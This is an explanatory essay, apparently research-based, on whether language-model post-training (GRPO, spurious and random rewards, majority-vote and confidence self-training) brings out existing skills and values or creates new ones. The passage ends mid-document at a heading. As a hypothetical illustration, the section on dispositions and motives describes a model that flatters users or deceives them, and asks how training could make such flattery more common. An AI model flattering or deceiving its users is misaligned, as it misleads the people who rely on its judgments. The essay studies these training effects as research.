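# Does Training Surface Values and Motives the Way It Surfaces Reasoning Skills?

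## Skills, dispositions and the training that changes them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, built in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns from trillions of words of existing writing. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, works through mathematics and declines some requests. Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds to a model and how much it only brings out. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sharpened the disagreement. It reports that a mathematics model's test score rose by 21.4 percentage points when it was trained with randomly assigned rewards, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so they cannot have taught the model any.

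A similar question arises about character. Suppose a model deceives its users after training, or treats them more kindly than it did before. Training may have given the model a new way of acting (creation), or made frequent something it already did occasionally (elicitation). The mathematics results suggest elicitation, at least for some models and some skills. Whether they also apply to character depends on what training does at each stage, and on what it means for a model to already have a trait that isn't a skill.

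### The stages of training

Pretraining takes most of the training time. The network predicts each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and training adjusts its parameters to make the true token more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, then 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. This took about 47 days, compared with about 9 for all of post-training. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from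 Human Feedback*). But base models have already had some exposure to assistant behaviour. The Olmo team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the middle portion of the pretraining data.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same prediction task as pretraining, but on different text. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and the network learns to predict the responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million. Because the model learns to copy these examples, it picks up their manner as well as their content, including how readily they praise the user.

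In preference optimization, a person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the older method, developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each response a score r. The chance that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 is then 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The developers then adjust the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization, which the Olmo team used, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Both methods move the model towards what the judges preferred, regardless of why they preferred it.

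Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with an automatic check. The model writes an answer, a program compares the final number with an answer key or runs the code against tests, and the reward is 1 or 0. Nobody supplies a worked solution. DeepSeek R1 made the method famous in January 2025 with a reinforcement learning run that used about 5% as much computing as pretraining, and Lambert reports that the share has grown considerably since. Researchers can also replace the check with a coin toss, which gives a spurious reward, unrelated to whether the answer is right. Or they can use a measure taken from the model's own outputs, such as agreement with its most common answer. This is called a label-free reward, and the model is in effect training itself.

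### The group-relative update

Many of these experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Sample a group of G answers to one prompt.
2. Score each answer, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score. The result is the answer's advantage: Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G.
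4. Adjust the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt doesn't change the model. Many teams therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80% of the time. The standard version also divides each advantage by the spread of the rewards and limits how much one update can shift the probability of an answer. If a coin toss decides the rewards, the advantages are calculated the same way, but a correct answer is as likely to score below the mean as above it.

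The update can only work on answers the model itself produced. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by rewarding several models only for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B gave the quotation in 3.52% of samples before training and 99.9% afterwards. A smaller model that began at 0.48% reached only 10%. Qwen3-8B never gave the quotation in 10,000 samples, so it never earned a reward and finished at zero. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on examples of the quotation first introduced the behaviour, bringing the rate to 42.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 100%.

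### Counting what a model can do: pass@k

To tell elicitation from creation, researchers need a measure of what a model could do before training. The usual one is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes the check. If a single answer passes with probability p, and the samples are independent, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems that their model solved on a single try with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives:

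| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number in a list | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reverse a cyclic encoding | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

In practice nobody knows p, so Chen and colleagues draw n samples, count the c that pass, and calculate the fraction of all possible sets of k samples that contain at least one success. That fraction is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 of 10 samples pass, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no success, so pass@3 is 64/120, or about 0.53.

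*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) extended pass@k from code to mathematics and visual reasoning, and used large values of k to test which problems a model can solve at all. If training raises pass@1 but doesn't change pass@k at large k, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve.

### Ability, moral knowledge, disposition and motive

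Solving a problem is a skill, and pass@k is a suitable measure of it. Character involves more than skill. For example, a user might show a model a weak business plan and ask for its opinion.

The model has the ability to write a flattering answer. Anyone can confirm this by asking for the most glowing assessment possible, and one good example is enough. A base model trained on a great deal of human writing will have this ability, and will also be able to write cruel or dishonest answers.

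The model also has moral knowledge, meaning knowledge of what people approve of. If asked whether an adviser should praise a bad plan to please its author, it answers no and explains why. We can't infer from this how the model itself would behave. A novelist can describe and condemn a swindler's methods without being especially dishonest or especially honest, and pretraining data contains plenty of text on both sides of the matter.

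Whether a model can flatter is a separate question from how often it does so when a user simply asks for an opinion. If it flatters in 60 of 200 ordinary conversations, it has a disposition to flatter, with a rate of 30% in conversations of that kind. Pass@1 is the relevant measure of this disposition. Pass@k at large k can mislead, because it can be high even for a model that flatters only once in 200 conversations, which is able to flatter but has little disposition to do so.

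Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measure values in much this way in *Value Drifts*. They define a value as the latent position behind a model's responses, and a stance as the position a single response takes. They cannot observe the latent position directly, so they estimate it from stances. The model gives five responses to each of 50 questions on a topic such as immigration, and a second model judges how far each response is supportive, opposed or neutral. The average over the topic is a disposition, which shows what the model tends to say about immigration but not why.

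The motive is the goal that explains the act. A model might praise the weak plan to win the reader's approval or to spare the author's feelings. It might also have no goal and follow a pattern from fine-tuning examples in which requests for an opinion got warm replies. In all three cases the author gets the same answer, but the answers can differ when someone else asks. Suppose an investor who hopes to hear that the plan is worthless asks about it in private. A model that was sparing the author's feelings can now be frank. A model that seeks approval will criticize the plan, and would criticize a good one too. A model that follows a pattern will respond to the wording of the request, whoever sent it.

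Training can change a model's dispositions without changing its abilities or moral knowledge. If judges prefer praise, preference optimization will increase how often a model flatters, even if the model could always flatter and still condemns flattery when asked. The model "already had" flattery in it only in the sense that it could already write in nearly any manner. The claim is more informative if it means that the base model already tended to flatter in ordinary use.

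Motives are harder still, because the GRPO update depends on the answers and their scores. Two motives that lead to the same answers on the training prompts earn the same rewards, so the reward provides no basis for strengthening one over the other unless the check also covers the model's written reasoning.

### What depends on the answer

If self-training only strengthens dispositions that a model already has, a developer can learn a good deal about the result by testing the model beforehand. The developer can sample the model in many ordinary situations and list what it occasionally does, since those are the behaviors that training could make common. For example, if a model never flattered anyone in 10,000 varied conversations, self-training should not make flattery common.

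However, a tester needs many samples. The film quotation that rose to 99.9% began at 3.52%, and a tester who read 20 answers would have missed it about half the time. At a rate of 0.48%, a tester who read 100 answers would miss it more often than not.

If training can create motives, developers learn less from an early test and have to put their effort into examining the reward and checking the model during and after training. Clay and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can teach behaviours that are nearly absent from the starting model, provided the reward gives credit for partial progress. On one competition mathematics problem, an all-or-nothing reward raised a model's success rate from 3.92% to 10.2%, while credit for each of five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. But a model that succeeds 3.92% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts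 (pass@128), so by that test the ability was there from the start. When the researchers first suppressed the rate of correct answers to zero, partial credit helped the model regain some of the steps but never the answer. The experiment shows that a better reward can amplify a behaviour that a cruder one leaves rare, but it is weaker evidence that training can create a new behaviour.

Lambert defends an elicitation view, in which the base model sets most of the potential and post-training extracts it. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the post-training. But he expects the view to hold only where post-training is light, and developers of leading models now spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

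Even when training works by elicitation, a model's current behaviour can be a poor guide to how training will change it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints of one model that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic and gave them the same training with rewards for correct answers. In their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. The researchers say the checkpoints differ in reachability, meaning how far a model can improve from its current state under a stated procedure and budget. If dispositions behave the same way, two models with the same low rate of flattery could respond very differently to the same reward, and a developer would need a short trial run of the training to tell them apart.

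## How random rewards can raise mathematics scores

Shao and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each training question, and varied only the reward rule between runs. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in algebra, number theory and other areas. The model solved 49.4% of them before this training.

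| Reward | An answer earns 1 if it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | wins a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | puts something in the box that the instructions ask for | 13.8 |

Score gains from random rewards are the hardest to explain because these rewards carry no information about the answer. Even an incorrect label carries some, since a wrong answer that the model often gives may come from mostly sound reasoning.

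The random, incorrect and format rewards did little for other model families. The two OLMo models stayed roughly flat with these rewards and improved clearly only with true ones. The Llama models gained little or got worse. Even Qwen's gains were smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 competition, whose questions appeared after the model's training data ended, rewards other than the true one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

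### Why random rewards should do nothing

Under GRPO, rewards assigned by coin flip discourage correct answers as often as they encourage them, so the fact that many rewarded answers are correct doesn't explain why random rewards help. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. In the standard version of GRPO, their advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 were equally likely and would have pushed every answer just as hard in the opposite direction.

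The general argument takes one line. The update from an answer y is its advantage A multiplied by ∇log π(y), the change in the parameters that makes y more probable. Because the coin ignores the answer, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[A · ∇log π(y)] = E[A] · E[∇log π(y)] = 0,

since the advantages in a group always sum to zero.

Even when the average update is zero, each update still changes the model, and a long series of random changes can add up to a large one. Mao and colleagues show that the size and typical directions of these changes depend on the model and the prompts, although their calculation doesn't predict whether scores will rise or fall. An explanation of the Qwen result therefore has to account for why random changes so often led to higher scores.

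### How clipping could favour likely answers

Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause is clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update can shift a probability. Their training made eight updates from each batch of answers. For every token, the algorithm tracks the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once that ratio passes 1.2, a rewarded answer no longer pushes the token up. Once it drops below 0.8, a punished answer no longer pushes the token down. With random rewards, this has the following effect:

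1. Between 0.8 and 1.2, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average.
2. Above 1.2, only the downward pushes remain, so the token tends to move back down.
3. Below 0.8, only the upward pushes remain, so the token tends to move back up.
4. A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 would reach its upper limit at 1.02, which is impossible. Clipping can push it up but never down.
5. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, and clipping pushes it down from there.

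Training therefore restricts increases in the probability of unlikely tokens but not of likely ones, and over many updates the model shifts towards what it already tends to write.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not run code, but 65% of its answers worked through the problem in Python and made up the program's output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. The researchers also raised it without training, by making every answer begin with a sentence proposing to use Python. This added 15.0 points to Qwen's score, but it cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Getting Qwen to write Python more often therefore produced much of the gain from random rewards, but writing Python helps only some models.

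The evidence that clipping causes the change of habit is weaker. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, scores did not rise on average, but a few runs still did well. They first offered clipping as a conjecture, but in their revised abstract of February 2026 they present the bias as something they have shown. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model with the same main settings and reached the opposite conclusion. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation doesn't rule out clipping as the cause, because ordinary updates point in random directions and a small but consistent bias could outweigh them over hundreds of steps. Their training runs are better evidence, since scores often improved without clipping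 and sometimes fell with it.

Chen and colleagues also measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates probability on a few outputs and high when it spreads probability over many. Clipping lowered entropy and removing it raised entropy, yet scores could improve in both cases. Random rewards can therefore raise a model's scores without making it concentrate more on the outputs it already favours. Both teams saw scores improve in some runs without clipping, so clipping can't be necessary for a gain. It may still explain why the gains in the original experiments were so consistent.

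### Whether the model had memorized the test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had seen MATH-500 during pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem, and Qwen answered only 2.0% correctly. These results are hard to explain unless a good part of MATH-500 was in Qwen's pretraining data.

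Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions so that it could not rely on memorized answers. Rewarding correct answers produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that spurious rewards help Qwen recall answers it has memorized.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this recall inside the network and concludes that particular layers switch the model from reasoning to memory. However, it counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This would include questions the model learned to solve in some other way, so the method can't show how much of the gain comes from memory.

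The starting score may also be too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when questions are in the official chat format, which pretraining had not prepared them for. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it gets without that format. Shao's team reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt, with no training, raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original with a better prompt, since prompting requires no training. By that standard, most of the 21.4-point gain only makes up for a poor default prompt.

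### Whether stronger models benefit more

Chen and colleagues instead base their explanation on the model's initial accuracy. A model that gets most answers right has few wrong answers that can be rewarded by chance. They measure the harm from random rewards as the advantage that correct answers should have received but didn't. If n of G answers are correct, the average harm is n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, it is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct.

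The formula explains why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve. With true rewards, the correct answers would receive a total advantage of n(G − n)/G. The average harm equals this entire useful signal, however strong the model is, and is the same for 2 correct answers out of 16 as for 14.

The experiments give the idea more support. A Llama model further trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 started at 65.6% on MATH-500 and improved with random rewards, although ordinary Llama models get worse. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much, even though it may also have been trained on the test. When Chen and colleagues used harder problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving, while two stronger models gained at first. These results suggest that memorizing the test is not enough to produce the effect, but they don't show that it is unnecessary,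 because the models used to make the improved Llama model also show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

### Reachability as an explanation

Mao and colleagues argue that neither clipping nor current accuracy is enough, and that the explanation has to include the model's reachability. They define this for a checkpoint θ₀, a test score J, a training budget B and a set of allowed training procedures:

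Reach_B(θ₀) = the highest expected value of J that any allowed procedure can attain within B.

Subtracting the current score J(θ₀) gives the improvement within reach. If the allowed procedures are those that never consult the answer key, random-reward training is one of them, and its expected gain is a lower limit on that improvement. Mao and colleagues prove that changing the answer key would not change the probability of any course of training under random rewards. The rewards therefore carry no information about which answers are right, although the model can still learn from the prompts and its own answers. Because the definition uses the expected score, the average gain over many runs, rather than the gain of the best run, estimates this lower limit.

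Most of their experiments use checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and arithmetic word problems generated from templates, with 800 problems for training and 200 for testing. Each run makes 500 updates. In one experiment, they compared the checkpoint at the end of general pretraining with another taken 5 billion tokens into mid-training, the stage that adds selected, task-focused text. They collected answers from each checkpoint, attached random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on each collection. Sixteen runs of each combination gave these results:

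| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting score (%) | Best final score (%) | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

For each source of answers, both checkpoints were trained with the same wrong answers rewarded and the same correct answers punished, but the later checkpoint gained more. The number of accidental rewards can't explain that difference. The source also mattered, since both checkpoints gained more on average from the later checkpoint's answers, as Chen and colleagues would predict. The run that reached 80% is weaker evidence than it looks, because its 66.5-point gain accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point mean.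 The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. They started from a checkpoint taken at the end of mid-training, which scored 20.5%, and did 32 runs with each of two kinds of prompt. One kind kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and the best of those runs ended at 68.5%. The other kind consisted entirely of random tokens, and scores in those runs stayed between 14.5 and 23% throughout. The researchers conclude that the instruction elicits behaviour that random updates can then strengthen.

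With the instruction, however, the mean final score was 17.5%, which is below the starting score. Four of the 32 runs gained more than ten points, but eight fell to 5% or lower. Without the instruction, the mean was 20.4%, almost unchanged from the start. The instruction made large changes possible, but more of them were declines than gains. The contrast may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the test questions included the same instruction. Training with it directly changed how the model responds to prompts like those in the test, whereas training on bare tokens changed how it responds to a different kind of input.

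### Three stages of training

Mao and colleagues then tested 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints, giving each four runs with true rewards and eight with random ones. They describe three stages. A dormant model barely improves with either reward, a receptive model improves only with true rewards, and an autodidactic (self-taught) model improves with both. One checkpoint from each stage shows the pattern:

| Stage | Training so far | Starting score (%) | Mean gain, true rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best random run (%) |
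|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| Autodidactic | 5 billion more, in mid-training | 13.5 | 85.9 | 26.8 | 77.5 |

The change from dormant to receptive is well supported, because true rewards produced large gains in most runs from the later part of pretraining. The autodidactic stage is much less stable. Even at the checkpoint in the table, four runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5% and the other four between 2.5 and 17.5%. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and was negative at four. The average gain over all 96 runs was about 3.7 points. The best run reached 89.5%, but identifying it would require the answer key.

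Some of the large gains also depend on how the researchers scored the answers. Their main scoring method accepts a correct number almost anywhere in the response, and 15 of the 96 runs ended at 50% or higher on this measure. When the researchers required the answer on a separate line, the format given in the instructions, all 15 fell below 50% and 11 scored zero. The main method can also make starting scores too low, because some base models answer the question and then write another one, and the method may pick up a number from the second. When the researchers ignored everything after the first answer, one OLMo-3 checkpoint's score before training rose from 15.5% to 53%, so a model could gain a good deal by learning to stop after its first answer.

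Still, a model that rose to 89.5% was probably not recalling memorized answers, because the researchers generated the test problems themselves. It may have been recalling the method, since OLMo-2's mid-training data included similar word problems. The pattern also appeared in other tasks and in one other model. Late in OLMo-3's mid-training, random rewards raised the mean score from 30% to 47.7%, and four of eight runs gained more than ten points. Wu and colleagues found no reliable gains on fresh arithmetic problems, which is compatible with these results. Most of Mao and colleagues' runs failed too, and an average over a few runs can easily hide an effect that depends on occasional large successes.

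### When the effect appears

The most dependable gains came from a model that often, but not always, followed a useful habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used Python in 65% of its answers, and doing so made them more accurate, so using it in more answers could raise the model's score. One of the OLMo models already used code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were right, compared with 40% of the rest, so strengthening the habit could not help. Random rewards are given regardless of whether a habit helps, and what they strengthen depends on what the model already does.

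The effect also depends on the training prompts. Mao and colleagues point to an experiment by Clay and colleagues in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when all the prompts were mathematical. With prompts from ordinary conversations, the model improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. Prompts on a single subject repeatedly elicit the same habits, so the random updates keep acting on those habits.

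If values work the same way, random rewards should change a disposition only when the model already shows it in a fair share of ordinary answers and the training prompts bring it out. They could increase flattery in a model that already flatters often, or frankness in one that is already mostly frank. Either would be a change in disposition, whether or not anyone approves of it. Researchers can use an answer key to check whether a stronger habit in mathematics is an improvement, but for a value, someone has to supply the standard separately.

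Researchers would also need to do many runs, because a striking change in one run could be luck, and to vary the wording of the test. A base model that answers a question about its values and then rambles on may seem to have no settled view. If training only taught it to stop after the first answer, its values could seem to have changed.

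## How majority-vote and confidence rewards sharpen existing answers

Unlike a coin toss, a majority vote pushes the model in a consistent direction, towards the answer it already gives most often. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the votes came from the model before training and stayed fixed throughout. Later methods take new votes as the model changes, which lets its preferences reinforce themselves.

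### The TTRL algorithm

The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing their answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most common one.
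3. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the winner of the vote, and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO adjusts the parameters using 32 of the 64 responses, and the changed model votes in the next round.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, but memorized problems and a poor default prompt make Qwen's gains hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved, from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, and its base version showed little sign of having memorized that test.

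The method can work even when most votes are wrong. At the start of training on the AIME, the vote picked the correct answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Suppose the correct answer is 204, and three of ten responses give 180 while the other seven each give a different wrong number. The vote picks 180, so three responses are wrongly rewarded, but the other seven correctly get nothing. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It explains the 92% better than it explains why the model improves, since training in this example makes only wrong responses more probable.

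Other methods reward confidence, which a program can read from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. No vote is necessary, so these rewards also work on text without a short final answer. The main variants are:

| Reward | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Probability | The product of the probabilities of all tokens in the response |
| Trajectory-level entropy | The average log-probability of those tokens |
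| Token-level entropy | How concentrated the model's predictions are at each token, on average |
| Self-certainty | How far those predictions are from treating every token as equally likely |

### Why the leading answer grows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, asked how a model could improve by training on its own outputs, which cannot add information that it lacks. They answer that a model may be better at recognizing a good response than at producing one. For example, calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can be very hard. They define "sharpening" as any training that moves a model towards responses that score higher on a measure of the model's own certainty. Sharpening improves performance only if those responses also tend to be better.

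For a majority vote, the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p be the leading answer's share of responses before training and q its share afterwards. The best q maximizes

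q − β[q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

The first term is the average reward, because a response earns 1 exactly when it gives the leading answer. The bracket is the divergence, which is zero when q = p. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β.

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the leading answer by exp(1/β). Put another way, the best policy multiplies the probability of each response that gives the leading answer by exp(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

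q = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

Responses with the same final answer earn the same reward, so their probabilities all grow by the same factor, whether the answer came from a lucky guess or a sound derivation.

If the leading answer starts with a 40% share and β = 0.5, then exp(1/β) is about 7.39, and the new share is 2.96/(2.96 + 0.6), or about 83%. A second round raises the share to 97% if the developers use the trained model as the new starting model. If they keep the original starting model, the second round has the same optimum as the first, so the share stays at 83%.

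The formula does not include the correct answer. If the 40% answer is wrong and the correct one starts at 35%, it falls to about 10% after one round and below 2% after two.

Confidence rewards have a similar effect but can be weaker when answers have similar probabilities. The simplest reward that Huang and colleagues study is the log-probability of the whole response. The best policy under this reward raises each response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and then rescales. With β = 0.5, three responses with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% would move to 52%, 35% and 13%. A majority-vote reward with the same β would raise the first to 83%.

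### Early gains and later collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough test of these rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They apply the formula repeatedly, resetting the starting model each round, and prove that the leading answer's share approaches 100%. The proof assumes that the leading answer never changes and that every update increases its share. The second assumption already contains much of the conclusion, so the measurements matter more than the proof. On four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 responses per vote, the leading answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7 and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 updates.

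He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. At first it matched or beat a model trained with true rewards on three sets of competition problems. Later its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Four confidence rewards produced the same pattern. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty strength and number of responses, but nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 updates.

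The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. The probability reward led to very short responses, because every extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. The two entropy rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. With these last three rewards, the model became more confident in ways that had little to do with choosing an answer. The calculation above doesn't account for this.

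Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, also found more problems with entropy rewards than with majority voting. They trained five models on six benchmarks with a fixed budget. Training collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations with an entropy reward, and in 3 with TTRL, the majority-vote method.

Whether training helps depends on how well the model's initial confidence tracks correctness. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward, and tracked the answer it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. In 22 cases that answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became surer of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two cases that improved, the response with the highest confidence reward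 was usually correct from early in training.

Whole models also differ in this way. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning underwent majority-vote training, more than 80% of its rewards stayed correct. For an ordinary base model of the same size, that share fell almost to zero within 200 updates. He et al. propose using the time to collapse as a test of how much a model would gain from true rewards, and across seven models, collapse time correlated strongly with that gain. In the fastest version of the test, however, three models collapsed within 22 updates and the other four lasted at least 112, so the evidence is close to a comparison of two groups.

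An average score can rise even when accuracy falls on many individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through TTRL. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, although its accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems and it learned to solve only 0.2% that it couldn't solve before. Most of the gain came from answering more reliably on problems it already often got right. Qwen3-4B, which reliably answered about three quarters of the problems at the start, got worse on only 0.8%.

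### How a wrong vote can help elsewhere

Practising on questions a model gets wrong can still improve its answers to other questions, so training does more than sharpen the leading answer to each question. He et al. trained a model on one problem at a time, using six problems on which its most confident responses were mostly wrong. In each run, two problems that were not in the training set went from wrong to right. The model had also corrected these two when it trained on them directly, so its confidence already favoured their correct answers. Training on an unrelated mistake apparently made the model act on its confidence more generally.

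The pattern also appeared with 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong. The majority answers stayed wrong for almost all of training, yet the model's scores improved on the AIME and the AMC, an easier competition.

A calculation for one question can't capture this, because all questions share the model's parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that in batches of 64 or more, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The effect of a wrong vote therefore depends on whether it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong votes. If one vote wrongly selects 12 and another wrongly selects 7/3, the two errors have little in common and tend to cancel out. Correct solutions share methods, so their effects add up.

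To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the answer key and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the true one. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the estimated cosine stayed at about 1. When they instead chose that 20% by a rule, reversing the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, it fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% by the same rule, the update pointed away from the true direction.

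Majority-vote errors behaved like the random ones. After 20 updates with majority-vote rewards, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer became correct on 13 of 66 hard, unseen problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. True rewards still gave better final results. This account doesn't explain the runs on a single problem, where there were no other questions to offset the error. Some broader change must have carried over in those runs, perhaps to the model's format or general decisiveness.

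Errors shared across questions may also explain why larger training sets are riskier. He and colleagues found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this with a model in which each of N questions has its own parameter and all of them share one more. The shared parameter might represent a preference for short answers or a particular number. Each question's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one receives the signal from every question. With more questions, individual answers take longer to settle, so a small shared bias has more time to grow. If it grows enough, every question ends with the same answer.

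In the simplest case, with two possible answers and three responses per vote, questions amplify the bias when each answer has a probability between 21% and 79%. Questions outside that range resist it. Removing the shared direction from a small transformer prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Ding did not run this test on a full-size language model.

### Close races and confident mistakes

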